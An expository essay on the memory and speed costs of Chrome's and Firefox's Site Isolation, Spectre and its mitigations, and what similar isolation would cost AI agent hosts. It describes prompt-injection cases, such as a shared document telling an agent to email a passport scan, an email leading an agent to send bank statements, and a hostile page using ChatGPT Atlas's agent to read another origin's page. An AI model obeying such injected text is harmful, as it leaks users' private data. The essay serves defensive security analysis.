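# The cost of isolation in browsers and in AI agent hosts

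## What isolation separates in a browser and in an agent host

Isolation keeps programs or data from different parties in separate compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one does not also get the contents of the rest. Operating systems have worked this way for decades. Web browsers adopted isolation later. Google's Chrome has kept pages from different web sites in separate processes by default on desktop computers only since 2018, under a design called Site Isolation. AI agents, in which a language model reads a user's data and acts on it, mostly have no comparable barrier, though some security researchers argue that they need one. Whether developers will build it depends in part on the overhead, and browser makers have already accepted similar overhead in software that people were using every day.

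### Processes, frames and sites

A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has given it. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 1)* explains that each process keeps its state in private memory and that processes exchange data by sending messages. The range of memory that a process can reach is its address space. Code in one process cannot normally read memory in another, and because the operating system and the hardware enforce this, the barrier holds even when the program inside the process has a bug. Separate processes use more memory, since each often has its own copy of common components such as the JavaScript engine.

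Chrome has one privileged browser process, which handles network requests and files, and many renderer processes, which turn a page's code into what the user sees and run its scripts. Renderers execute code written by strangers, so Chrome limits what they can do to the computer. Before Site Isolation, a single renderer process could hold pages from several sites. This happened often because web pages embed other pages in iframes, as when a news page shows another company's advertisement. Only a rule in the browser's code, the same-origin policy, stopped the advertisement's script from reading the page around it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a user who has a bank's page and an attacker's page open together. The policy prevents the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's.

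Site Isolation keeps that rule and backs it with the operating system's separation between processes. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a page with three documents from a.com and one from b.com. The browser needs two renderer processes to show it. The a.com process holds only a placeholder for the b.com frame. When a script in a.com sends that frame a message, the browser process passes it to the b.com process. The text of the b.com document never has to enter the a.com process's memory.

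Chromium's *Site Isolation* defines a site as the scheme and registered domain, without subdomain, port or path. The site of https://foo.example.com:8080 is therefore https://example.com, while its origin is the combination of scheme (https), host (foo.example.com) and port (8080). A page at https://accounts.example.com has a different origin but the same site, and the two pages can share a process. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that browsers consult a public list that includes github.io as a suffix, like .com, so each project hosted there is a separate site.

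Google chose to isolate by site, the coarser unit, for compatibility. Some pages change a property named document.domain so that they can work with pages on sibling subdomains, and Reis and colleagues report that up to 13.4% of page loads do this. Isolating by origin would have given more protection but broken more pages. On Android phones, where memory is scarcer, Chrome uses partial isolation. It gives dedicated processes to the sites most likely to hold personal information, such as those a user logs into, and lets the others share.

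### What an agent host holds

An agent host is the application that runs a language model, gives it tools and data, and carries out the actions the model chooses. ChatGPT and browsers with built-in assistants are examples. Suppose a user types "book the trip in Maya's email". The email announces a meeting in Tokyo and links to a shared document where colleagues have listed the dates, the budget and some hotels. The assistant has to read the email, open the document and make a booking with a travel service.

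The model takes in text and produces text, but doesn't open anything itself. Its context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Engineers measure the context's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. More tokens generally require more computing and cost more money.

The host first puts its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into the context. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for Maya's message. The host runs the search and adds the email to the context. A second tool call brings in the shared document. A third sends the city and dates to the travel service, and the host adds the service's offers to the context. To pay, the model needs a passport number and card details. The host may have these in persistent memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations. *ISOLATEGPT*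 (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight booking in which the system fills in the traveller's personal and payment details from memory.

By now a single context contains a passport number and text from the user, Maya, everyone who can edit the document and the travel service. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports the same arrangement among the third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT, which share one store with no partitions and no record of who contributed what. The sharing is deliberate. A user can ask for a flight to Tokyo and then say "add the departure to my calendar", and the second request works because the model can still see the flight app's answer when it calls the calendar app.

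The same sharing makes prompt injection possible, in which text in the data an agent reads causes the model to follow someone else's instructions. In the example, one of the document's editors might add a line saying that travellers must email a passport scan to a certain address before booking. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the technique to phishing and describes a similar attack, in which an incoming email leads an agent to look up the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Hosts label messages as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give them priority in that order. But this training only makes a model less likely to obey the wrong party, whereas an address space makes a forbidden read fail.

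Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026 and carried out a complete attack on one of them, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. A hostile page used the agent to obtain the content of an embedded page from another origin. The same-origin policy still applied to scripts, but the agent could read both pages, so against this attack the policy was only as strong as the model's resistance to injected text.

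### Four places to draw the line

Splitting by source means keeping data from different sources in separate contexts, model instances or memories, with controlled exchange between them. A source is the party a piece of data came from. In the example, the sources are the user, Maya, the document's editors and the travel service. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "isolation" more broadly, to also cover the boundary between a model's decision and its execution, and the boundaries between cooperating agents.

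The process that runs a tool is the easiest thing to separate, and many hosts already separate it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the host opens a separate connection to each tool server, and the design principles forbid a server to read the whole conversation or see into another server. A flaw in the travel tool would therefore not expose the mailbox. However, the host keeps the full conversation, and the protocol makes it responsible for combining context from all the connections, so the email, the document and the hotel offers still end up together in the model's input.

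*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes the same pattern in browsers. An agent called BrowserOS reads a news article in one tab and sends a summary of it from Gmail in another. Each tab can have its own renderer process, but the agent still has to carry text from one site to the other. The mixing therefore happens in the agent, not in the tool process, which is the part of an agent host that most resembles a browser's renderer.

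The mixing happens in the context, which Wang and colleagues compare to an address space. In their proposed design, the host creates a new context each time it invokes an app, gives it a summary of what the user wants, and checks the result before adding it to the main conversation. For the trip, one context would hold the shared document and have no access to mail or payment. The line about passport scans could still mislead the model in that context, but the model could not send a scan anywhere from there. The context would return dates, a budget and a hotel name to the main context.

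The likeness to a browser also weakens here. Chrome's browser process can forward a message from a.com to b.com without acting on its contents. If the host uses a language model to check the document's answer, that model has to read the answer, and an instruction hidden there can influence the checker too. Wang and colleagues think no arrangement of contexts can remove this limit. Wu and colleagues reduce the exposure by having ordinary code pass the messages and accept only formats that the apps have declared in advance. This code can verify that a value is a date but not that a free-text hotel recommendation is honest, so their system asks the user about such strings.

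A model instance is a running copy of the model, distinct from the text it processes. One instance can process the email's context and then the document's, much as one processor runs many programs. IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues built, instead gives each app its own instance, so the mail app and the travel app could even use different models. Separate contexts already keep the document's text out of the model's work on the email. Separate instances would also protect against leaks through shared hardware or software, such as side channels, which are timing or physical effects that reveal data the program's rules keep hidden.

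If every source can write to one stored memory, the false rule about passport scans may still be there when the user books another trip, even in a new chat with a clean context. With separate memories, the document's content would stay in a store that the travel service's context does not read, and the passport number would stay out of the document's store. IsolateGPT gives each app its own memory and keeps a central one in the host, from which it releases data to an app with the user's consent. Wu and colleagues argue that this separation is useful even without an attacker, because a model asked for "personal data" by a travel app might hand over what it had collected for a medical appointment.

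All four separations depend on knowing whose data is whose, which is easier in a browser. Chrome computes a page's site from its address, but the shared document has one address and several authors, and Maya's email may quote someone else's message. Published designs often isolate whole apps instead, which puts every sender in a mailbox into the same compartment. Wu and colleagues openly accept this limit. Their system tries to stop a malicious email from spreading to the cloud drive, but not from corrupting the mail app. Chrome similarly chose to isolate sites rather than origins, but apps are a much coarser unit, because a company's subdomains are usually related and the senders in an inbox need not be.

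### Two kinds of cost

Overhead is the extra memory, time, tokens or money that isolation uses for the same work. If the host reads the shared document in a separate context, it makes at least one more model call and repeats some instructions, and the user waits a little longer for the same booking. The usefulness penalty consists of tasks that succeed without isolation but, with it, fail or need more effort from the user. If the document says "same hotel as Maya, unless it is over budget", a planner that receives only dates and prices from the document cannot act on that sentence, so it books the wrong room or has to ask the user.

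A design can require little computing but make an assistant much less useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that when the user presses a button, Firefox's AI Mode sends the model the text of the outer page but leaves out any embedded frames. This takes no additional computing, but the assistant cannot summarise a page whose main content is in a frame. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in Atlas, in which the agent starts without access to the user's accounts. The agent could compare hotels in Tokyo in this mode, but it could not open Maya's email.

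IsolateGPT's main drawback is overhead. Wu and colleagues report that it matched an unisolated system's functionality on their benchmarks, with an overhead below 30% for about three-quarters of the queries and more for the rest. When two apps collaborate, three of the six steps require the user's consent, unless the user has granted a standing permission. These interruptions also affect usefulness, but the functionality result omits them because the benchmarks measure only completed tasks.

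A saving on one side also doesn't have to reappear on the other. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their mechanism for enforcing the same-origin policy on the agent in BrowserOS preserves utility with only a small runtime overhead. A single figure for "the cost of isolation" would hide these differences, so any comparison with browsers has to be made separately for each side.

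### The argument from browsers to agents

Parts of the argument are common in writing on agent security. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces attacks on several agentic browsers to inadequate isolation and likens them to flaws that web developers spent years learning to prevent. Wu and colleagues note that browsers began with access rules and added process isolation when those proved inadequate. *Confused ChatGPT* discusses an earlier example, the Multics operating system of the 1960s, and argues that mature platforms accepted the overhead of isolation before they admitted third parties.

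Browsers do not fit that last pattern. They ran code from strangers for many years before they gave each site its own process, and this makes them the closer precedent for agent hosts, which have also let the third parties in already. ChatGPT's directory listed 888 apps by May 2026. Spelled out, the reasoning from one case to the other has four premises:

1. Isolation in browsers had a bearable cost.
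2. Browser makers adopted it because an attack left them no cheaper defence.
3. Agent hosts face a comparable cost.
4. A comparable event would lead agent developers to adopt isolation.

The main evidence for premise 1 is the 9–13% memory overhead that Reis and colleagues report for Chrome. Premise 2 concerns motive, which the dates alone cannot establish, because Google was already working on Site Isolation when the Spectre attacks made it urgent.

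Premise 3 looks the most doubtful at the outset, more because isolation could make an agent less useful than because of its overhead. A browser loses little by separating a news page from the bank page in the next tab, since the news page seldom needs to read it, whereas the trip assistant has to combine an email, a document and a booking. Premise 4 depends on premise 2, since an attack on agents would have the same effect only if it too ruled out the defences with less overhead. Premise 4 also assumes that isolation would stop the attack, but isolation might not stop a false hotel recommendation that passes through an approved channel.

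## What Site Isolation cost and what it left unprotected

The 9–13% figure for memory comes from a two-week experiment on Chrome users that began on 1 October 2018. Reis and colleagues compared two equally large groups running Chrome 69 on Windows desktops and laptops, one with Site Isolation and one without. All the users had left Chrome's usage reporting on. Google had launched Site Isolation that July, so the experiment tested a finished product on real browsing, with many tabs open and the obscure sites that laboratory tests tend to leave out. The figure is therefore good evidence for premise 1, at least for desktop computers in 2018.

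### Processes and memory

The median user had 6.0 different sites open at once. Site Isolation never puts two sites in one process, so it needs at least one renderer process for each open site. The median number of renderer processes rose 43.5%, from 4.4 to 6.2. At the 99th percentile, it rose 50.6%, from 35.0 to 52.7.

Memory grew much less. The table shows the total private memory (memory not shared between processes) that Reis and colleagues measured across all of Chrome's processes.

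| Percentile of memory use | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 353 MB | 398 MB | 12.6% |
| 50th | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12.3% |
| 75th | 1,118 MB | 1,241 MB | 11.0% |
| 95th | 2,857 MB | 3,131 MB | 9.6% |
| 99th | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 8.6% |

The two groups loaded about the same number of pages, and their numbers of open tabs differed by at most 1.5%, so lighter browsing does not explain the small increase.

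The extra processes mostly took over existing work. When a news page embeds another company's advertisement, the advertisement's text and script data move to a second process without being duplicated. The additional memory is what that process needs before it loads any page. Individual renderers therefore became smaller, with memory use falling from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB at the median and from 714.2 MB to 509.7 MB at the 99th percentile. Renderers also had shorter lifetimes, by 4.3% at the median and 55.5% at the 99th percentile.

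Total memory rose with Site Isolation. Multiplying the median number of renderers by their median size wrongly suggests that the memory used by renderers fell by about a third, from 384 MB to 262 MB. The median size probably fell so far because many of the new processes hold only a small frame, while the few large pages stayed large.

The totals give a better estimate of the memory used per additional process. At the 99th percentile, about 18 more processes accompanied about 500 MB more memory, or 28 MB each. The same division at the median gives 42 MB. The users with the most memory in use are not necessarily those with the most processes, so these figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. A few tens of megabytes per process is small compared with a heavy page, which can take several hundred. The percentage increase therefore gets smaller down the table, although the heaviest users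 had the largest increase in megabytes.

A laboratory test of the same browser gave much worse figures. Reis and colleagues loaded eleven well-known sites one at a time, in a single tab, with nothing else running. The gaming site wowprogress.com needed ten renderer processes and used 89% more memory than without isolation. Amazon and the travel site seatguru.com both needed five, but memory use rose by 5% for Amazon and 31% for seatguru.com, because Amazon's page already used so much memory that the fixed overhead of the processes added proportionally less. Google's home page has no frames from other sites and still used 4% more, for a reason explained below.

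In ordinary use, a frame often adds less overhead than this because other tabs are open. The median user had four. If two tabs contain frames from the same advertising company, one process can serve both, which cannot happen in a test with one tab. Pages with as many frames as wowprogress.com may also be a small part of most people's browsing. Wu and colleagues measured IsolateGPT's overhead on benchmark queries, so their evidence is closer to this laboratory test than to the field experiment.

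### Speed

Site Isolation raised the share of navigations that cross a process boundary from 5.73% to 56.0%. Each crossing may require a new process, which takes time to start. Reis and colleagues measured the time from the start of a navigation until the first text or image appears. It grew by only 2.25% at the 25th percentile, from 457 to 467 milliseconds, and by 1.58% at the 99th, from 14.6 to 14.8 seconds. Frames from different sites can now load in parallel, which offsets some of the delay.

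Site Isolation slowed the back and forward buttons more. At the 25th percentile the wait grew by 28.3%, though this was only 50 milliseconds (from 177 to 227). At the 99th percentile it grew by 6.8%, from 4,637 to 4,952 milliseconds. When a user goes back, Chrome often has the page stored already, so there is no network wait to overlap with the time a new process takes to start.

Scrolling also became slightly slower. On a page with frames from several sites, the browser process sometimes has to query the outer page's process to find which frame is under the pointer before it can deliver the event. The delay for mouse scrolling grew by 1.3% at the median and 8.6% at the 99th percentile, and for touch scrolling by 2.6% and 10.7%. The delay for key presses hardly changed, because the browser process already tracks which frame has keyboard focus.

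With Site Isolation, the browser process had more messages to pass, and its average processor use at the 99th percentile rose from 32.0% to 34.6%. The average for each renderer fell from 47.7% to 31.8%, because more renderers were sharing the work. These figures are for single processes, so they do not show whether total processor use rose.

### How Chrome's developers kept the overhead down

The largest saving came from sharing processes within a site. A renderer may hold many documents, as long as they all come from the same site. When a page embeds a frame from example.com and another tab already contains something from example.com, Chrome puts the frame into the existing process. However, a frame that hangs or crashes can make the others in its process do the same. Reis and colleagues thought sharing was worth this risk for frames, which usually need less memory than whole pages.

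For pages in their own tabs, Chrome shares processes only after the number of processes reaches a soft limit, which depends on the machine. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* gives the example of a limit of 100 and a user with 50 tabs open at example.com and 50 at example.org. Another example.com tab joins one of the existing example.com processes, but a chromium.org tab gets a 101st process. The limit has to be soft because a user can always open more sites than it allows. An early version of Chromium offered a mode that put all of a site's tabs into one process from the start, but it worked badly when a process had too many tabs.

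Reis and colleagues estimate that without any process sharing, the 99th percentile would have been as high as 79.7 processes. One process for each open site would have meant 41.9, and the actual figure of 52.7 is closer to that. Sharing weakens the protection against crashes, but two different sites never share a process, so the protection against data theft is unchanged.

Two other measures hide process startup time. Chrome starts the new renderer while it waits for the site's server to respond, so the process is often ready when the page arrives. It also keeps a spare renderer running that is not yet assigned to any site. When a navigation needs a new process, Chrome locks the spare to the new site and starts another spare in the background. This explains the 4% for Google's home page in the laboratory test, where the spare was the only additional process. Chrome does not keep a spare on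 devices with little memory or when memory runs short.

Without the spare process, Site Isolation would have delayed the first appearance of a page by 5.1% at the 25th percentile instead of 2.25%. For back and forward navigation, the delay would have been 40.7% instead of 28.3%. Chrome's developers used extra memory to reduce these delays, and the memory figures in the table already include it.

Other measures to limit overhead did reduce protection. At first, Chrome let browser extensions share processes with each other. It also kept some frames in the same process as the page that contained them, even when the page's author had marked them as untrusted with the iframe sandbox. Extensions have had separate processes since Chrome 92, and Chromium on desktop has run sandboxed frames in a separate process from their parent page since version 127. The 2018 experiment came before both changes,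 so it did not measure their overhead. Chromium's project page still gives a figure from Chrome 67, which used about 10–13% more memory with many tabs open. The experiment also came before Chrome 70, in which Google turned off compiler defences against Spectre on desktop that had slowed some programs by up to 15%.

### The work of building it

The largest burden of Site Isolation was the engineering work, which users never saw. Reis and colleagues report that over five years, about 350 people made some 4,000 changes, adding or altering about 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. Twenty of those people did 72% of the work.

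The project was so large because engineers had built browsers on the assumption that all of a page's frames run in the same process. For example, the command that searches for a word in a page used to go through the frames one after another inside a single process. With Site Isolation, the browser process has to collect results from each renderer and combine them, even if one has crashed. It must also avoid revealing to one site whether the word occurs in another site's frame. Printing, screen readers, keyboard focus and developer tools all needed similar changes.

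Google reduced the risk by releasing Site Isolation in stages. It first separated web frames from the extension pages that contained them, which affected about 1% of page loads. Next, it let company administrators choose sites to isolate, and they reported at least 24 problems. Google then tried full isolation on a growing share of ordinary users.

Mozilla faced the same task with Firefox, in a project called Fission, and was much more worried about memory. At the time, Firefox ran four content processes, its name for renderers, however many sites were open. In *Fission MemShrink Newsletter #1*, sent to Mozilla's developers, Maglione (2018) estimated that an average session would need at least 100. An empty content process used 17 to 21 MB on Windows 10 and 25 to 35 MB on Linux and macOS, or about 2 to 3.5 GB for 100 processes. To keep the total below 1 GB, Mozilla had to bring each process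 below 10 MB. Maglione warned that few large savings were left, and that developers would have to remove hundreds of small items, some of only 5 KB.

A figure of 1.1 GB also appears in that discussion, as an example of narrowly missing the target and not as a forecast. A colleague had asked whether 90 processes instead of 100 would prevent a release. Maglione replied that Mozilla could not choose the number, because it depends on which pages people open, and that a better question would be whether an overhead of 1.1 GB would prevent a release. Maglione preferred not to guess the answer.

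Maglione's estimate of 100 processes was a cautious figure for what typical users would reach regularly, though not all the time. It was based on counts of the origins that popular pages load, and a single TechCrunch page regularly loaded 30. Randell Jesup, another Mozilla developer, reported in the same discussion that ten tabs in Chrome with Site Isolation had produced about 80 renderers. The estimate was reasonable for planning for occasional peaks, but much too high as a guide to most people's ordinary use, if Firefox's users browse at all like Chrome's. Three months later, Chrome's field experiment, which sampled browsers at intervals, found that even the 99th percentile was 52.7 processes.

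Mozilla made its processes smaller, though not as small as it had hoped. Its *Project Fission/Memory* records the memory used by a content process showing a blank page. On Windows, that memory fell from 21.5 MB in the second quarter of 2018 to 15.1 MB in the third quarter of 2019. It fell from 34.3 to 19.5 MB on Linux and from 32.7 to 24.6 MB on macOS, even though a change of test machines in early 2019 had raised the readings.

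These savings allowed Firefox to use more processes before Fission was ready. Firefox 66 doubled the default number of content processes from four to eight. According to *Doubling the Number of Content Processes in Firefox*, a blog post by a Mozilla engineer, total memory use on 64-bit Windows stayed almost the same up to the 75th percentile and rose by 9% at the 95th. These figures compare a test version from about the start of the memory project with one that had both the savings and the extra processes. Users therefore noticed little change, but the same work would have reduced memory use if Firefox had kept four processes. The same engineer had earlier tested Firefox without those savings. With 30 tabs open on 64-bit Windows, going from one content process to eight raised memory use from 690 to 1,338 MiB, so Firefox's memory use too grew much more slowly than its process count.

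### What compatibility left exposed

In a browser, the usefulness penalty is pages that stop working or work less well, and Chrome's was very small. Reis and colleagues received around 20 reports of faults in the new code during several months of deployment, and none was serious enough for them to turn Site Isolation off.

Site Isolation also changed how pages behave in a few ways. If a page resizes a frame and then sends it a message, the frame may now receive the message before the size update. Some pages relied on the old order, but web standards had never guaranteed it, so Google advised the developers of those pages to change them. One frame can also crash while the rest of the page keeps running, which most users would probably prefer to losing the whole page. Chromium also lists a problem with code that pages run when the user closes a tab, which may not always run.

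The overhead stayed small largely because Chrome left some data unprotected where protecting it would have broken pages. For example, Chrome isolates sites rather than origins because some pages change document.domain. Such pages can use each other's scripts and contents directly, so they must share a process. In separate processes, they could block each other or change the same object at the same time. Site Isolation therefore does not protect accounts.example.com from an attack by forum.example.com.

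This compromise has become less necessary over time because browser makers have changed the platform so that finer isolation breaks fewer pages. Chromium now ignores changes to document.domain by default, unless a site sends a header to keep the old behaviour. Desktop Chrome still locks its processes to sites, but a web developer can ask for a process for a single origin, and an administrator can require one. An experimental setting gives every origin its own process.

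Files that pages include from other sites are the bigger gap. Pages have always been able to load images, video, style sheets and scripts from any site, and many could not work without them. Chrome delivers these files to the renderer process of the page that requests them. A bank that puts account data in a script file therefore exposes it to any page that loads the script, with or without Site Isolation. Images are a more awkward case, because a page could previously display another site's image without being able to read it. To keep images out of the renderer, Chrome would have had to combine many more separate layers into each page, which Reis and colleagues judged too complex. In their review of Chrome's security bugs, they mention 14 that let an attacker steal images or media from other sites.

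The same freedom lets an attacker get around process isolation. Suppose an attacker's page contains an image tag that points to the user's account data at a bank. The browser requests the data with the user's login cookie, and the bank sends it. The data isn't an image, so nothing appears on the screen, but it is now in the memory of the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack could read it.

Chrome blocks this with a filter called Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB), which runs outside the renderer and stops certain responses from other sites before they reach the renderer's process. It covers HTML, which makes up web pages, and JSON and XML, which sites use to send data. A page has no legitimate reason to load any of these as an image or script, except for SVG images, a kind of XML that CORB lets through. CORB also lets a response through if the site that sent it has explicitly allowed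 the requesting page to read it.

CORB checks the beginning of each file as well as the label the server attaches to it, because servers often get the label wrong. Many real JavaScript libraries, for example, arrive marked as HTML. Reis and colleagues found that a filter that trusted the labels would block 20% of responses. When a file is labeled HTML, CORB blocks it if it starts with an HTML document declaration and passes it to the page if it starts with JavaScript. Some scripts begin with an HTML comment, so CORB tries to skip comments before deciding. With this check, it blocks under 1% of responses, and most of those blocks don't change how the page behaves.

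When CORB can't confirm a file's type, it lets the file through. A file written to be both valid HTML and valid JavaScript will also pass. A site can close this gap by sending a header that makes browsers rely on its content-type labels, but its developers have to add that header themselves. The two percentages count blocked responses, so they show how much of the web a strict rule would have disturbed, but not how much sensitive data still gets past the filter.

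Other gaps had less to do with compatibility. Site Isolation does not protect against processor flaws that leak data from one process to another. A page can also learn something about another site by measuring how long a frame takes to load, whichever process the frame runs in. At launch, Site Isolation was meant to stop attacks that read a process's memory, but an attacker who took full control of a renderer could still lie to the browser process about which site the renderer belonged to. Google's *Improving Site Isolation for Stronger Browser Security* (2019) announced protection against such attackers on desktop in Chrome 77, more than a year after the launch.

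Even so, reports to Chrome of bugs that let one site get around the same-origin policy fell from nine in the six months before deployment to two in the six months after. Reis and colleagues say that Site Isolation limited the damage from those two. These are small numbers, and researchers may have lost interest in such bugs because they were now worth less. But in return for the overhead, most desktop users got real protection for most of what a site would want to keep private.

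### Partial isolation on phones

In Chrome 77 for Android, Google limited Site Isolation to sites where users enter passwords. According to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), once Chrome detects a user typing a password on a site, it gives that site its own process on later visits and remembers the choice on the device. It also starts with a list of the sites where mobile users most often enter passwords, so a new phone has some protection from the first day.

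Site Isolation on Android increases memory use by about 3–5% in practice. The increase is smaller than on desktop because Chrome isolates fewer sites on Android. Isolating the same sites would probably increase memory use more on a phone than on desktop. Reusing existing renderers for new frames did much to limit the increase on desktop, but it saves less memory on phones, which have less memory to begin with. Android closes background processes to free memory, so there are fewer renderers for a new frame to join.

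Chromium does not use Site Isolation at all on devices with less than about 2 GB of memory, so it never needs to run several renderers for one tab there. Where partial isolation applies, the browser process must also stop shared renderers from requesting an isolated site's data. Full isolation does not need this rule, because each process has one site and can request only that site's data.

Partial isolation protects only the sites the browser selects. The first version looked for sites where users typed passwords, so it could miss sites where they used a button such as "Sign in with Google" instead. In July 2021, Google extended isolation in Chrome 92 to sites with this kind of login and to sites that send a header to keep their windows separate from those of other sites. Google reported no noticeable effect on memory or performance, but said that isolating every site was still "too costly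 for most Android devices".

That was still Google's policy in 2026, when Chromium's documentation listed partial isolation for Android devices with 2 GB or more of memory. It listed none for WebView, the component that other Android apps use to show web pages, or for Chrome on iPhones, which uses Apple's browser engine. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* says that users who turn on Android's Advanced Protection, which is meant for people at unusual risk such as journalists and politicians, get full isolation if their phone has at least 4 GB of memory. For everyone else, Chrome isolates a site only after the user logs in or submits a form there.

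Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Desktop computers could handle the overhead of full isolation, but eight years later Google still did not impose it on most phone users, even though Spectre-like attacks threaten them too.

Firefox's recent history on Android is similar, though bugs have played a larger part. Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026) announced Site Isolation in version 147 on 13 January. The feature covered only sites that Firefox classified as "high value", and according to Mozilla Support's *Site-isolation on Android*, Mozilla turned it off again in version 147.0.2 because of bugs. In August Mozilla (2026) invited users of the regular release to turn on partial isolation as an experiment and report problems with memory, battery life or crashes. In September one user complained, based on one phone, that Firefox had become much slower and used more battery.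 Mozilla's staff said that month that they still aimed to make isolation the default.

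## Why browser makers accepted the cost

Google began work on Site Isolation years before the disclosure of Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a time-saving feature of modern processors. Google's Project Zero and other security researchers disclosed Spectre on 3 January 2018, and by 11 July Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of Chrome's desktop users. Mozilla and Apple, whose browsers faced the same attacks, moved much more slowly. The timing suggests that Spectre influenced Google's decision to accept the overhead, but it probably wasn't the only reason.

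### How Spectre reads memory

A processor may need several hundred clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory. If the next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back, but any data it loaded in the meantime stays in its cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. A program can detect this because cached data takes less time to read.

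Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* how a web page's code can read data from the browser process that runs it. If an attacker's page and a bank's page share a process, the attacker could steal data from the bank's page.

1. The attacker's script reads valid positions in one of its own lists, over and over. Before each read, the browser's code checks that the position is inside the list, and the processor comes to predict that this check will pass.
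2. The script then asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, where a byte of the bank's data happens to lie. It has also pushed the list's length out of the cache, so the check will be slow.
3. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the bank's byte, a number from 0 to 255. The script's next instruction uses that number to pick one of 256 places in a second list. If the byte is 72, the processor loads place 72 into the cache.
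4. The list's length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the byte. Place 72 stays in the cache.
5. The script times a read of each of the 256 places. Place 72 is the fastest, so the byte was 72.

Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the memory of the browser process running it. The program can repeat its steps to read other bytes and, in principle, everything in the process.

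The attack doesn't need a bug in the browser, because the check always gives the right answer but gives it too late. Browsers that ran several sites in one renderer process had relied on such checks to keep one site's data from another site's script. This reliance was common well beyond browsers. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) mentions experimental operating systems in which all programs share one address space and only the programming language keeps them apart.

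Side channels before Spectre mainly threatened programs, such as encryption code, that were actively working on a secret, and developers could harden those programs one by one. Spectre also exposes unused data in memory.

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, built attacks to test their defences. Using JavaScript and a coarse clock, they leaked over 10 bytes per second. At 10 bytes per second, an attacker who knows where to look can copy a 32-character password in about three seconds, while copying all 42.3 MB of the median isolated renderer's memory would take about seven weeks. The attack is therefore practical mainly for short secrets, but those include passwords and card numbers.

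### The cheaper defences

The last step of the attack needs a clock, so browser makers started there. Most major browsers reduced the precision of scripts' clocks to 20 microseconds or even 1 millisecond, and some added random variation. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a program running at the same time share memory. One part can then count upwards continuously while another reads the count as a precise clock. According to Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks*, Chrome disabled the feature on 5 January, two days after the disclosure.

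Coarse clocks slowed attackers but did not stop them. On a 3 GHz processor, a delay of a few hundred cycles lasts about 0.1 microseconds, too short to measure with a clock that ticks every 20 microseconds. But an attacker can repeat the delay several hundred times in a row and time the total. Mcilroy and colleagues showed, in a mathematical model of a processor, that this kind of amplification can make any timing difference measurable with a clock of any resolution.

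Browsers also contain many features that can be used as clocks, though they weren't designed for it, and Chrome's security team found it difficult to list them all. In June 2018, two weeks before Google announced Site Isolation for all desktop users, *Overcoming (some) Spectre browser mitigations* (Hadad and Afek, 2018) showed a way around some of these defences. The defences had also harmed legitimate software. Reis and colleagues give the example of AutoCAD, a design program whose web version relied on SharedArrayBuffer.

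Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers, which turn a page's scripts into machine code. The bluntest change was to put a barrier at every branch, so that the processor waits for the branch's check before it loads more data. Mcilroy and colleagues found that this made Octane, a JavaScript speed test, take 2.8 times as long. Retpoline, which stops the processor from predicting where certain jumps lead, made the test take about 1.5 times as long.

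Masking caused a smaller slowdown because it lets the processor continue. The compiler adds a calculation that multiplies the requested position by 1 if it is inside the list and by 0 if it isn't. In the example above, the processor would read the start of the attacker's own list instead of the bank's byte. Masking list positions slowed Octane by 10%, and a broader version that also covered other kinds of check slowed it by 19%. The slowdown of up to 15% came from some of these compiler changes, which Google shipped in Chrome 64 to 67.

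Even with this overhead, the compiler changes covered only some forms of Spectre. In variant 4, which researchers disclosed in May 2018, the processor reads from a place in memory before an earlier write to that place has finished, so it briefly works with an old value. To guard against this, a compiler would have to assume that whenever the program reads back something it has just stored, it might get the old value.

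McIlroy and colleagues found no effective software defence against Spectre variant 4. Protecting just one kind of temporary storage would have meant redesigning the part of the compiler that generates machine code. They thought this might take years and still leave gaps. The millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser would have needed protection too. Intel and AMD offered a hardware setting that blocks variant 4, but it was off by default.

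Variant 4 was also difficult to exploit. In the V8 team's tests, the attack produced correct results only 0.01% of the time at first, and at most 20% after improvements. The team's conclusion that software could not stop every leak is sound, but it doesn't mean that every leak was equally dangerous to users.

*A year with Spectre* (2019) reports that V8's engineers thought their effort on Spectre was out of proportion to the threat, because ordinary bugs in V8 could let an attacker read memory faster than Spectre could, change it, or even run any code. The defences were also difficult to maintain. At least once, a later improvement to the compiler accidentally removed some of them.

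The Chrome security team's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, in a version dated 29 May 2018, quotes an email from Daniel Clifford reporting that the people working on V8 were increasingly convinced there was "no viable alternative to Site Isolation". Their judgement deserves some weight because they had built the alternatives. Work outside Google also partly supported it, since Apple's engineers had made what the V8 team called a heroic effort against variant 4 and had not solved it either.

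### What isolation gave back

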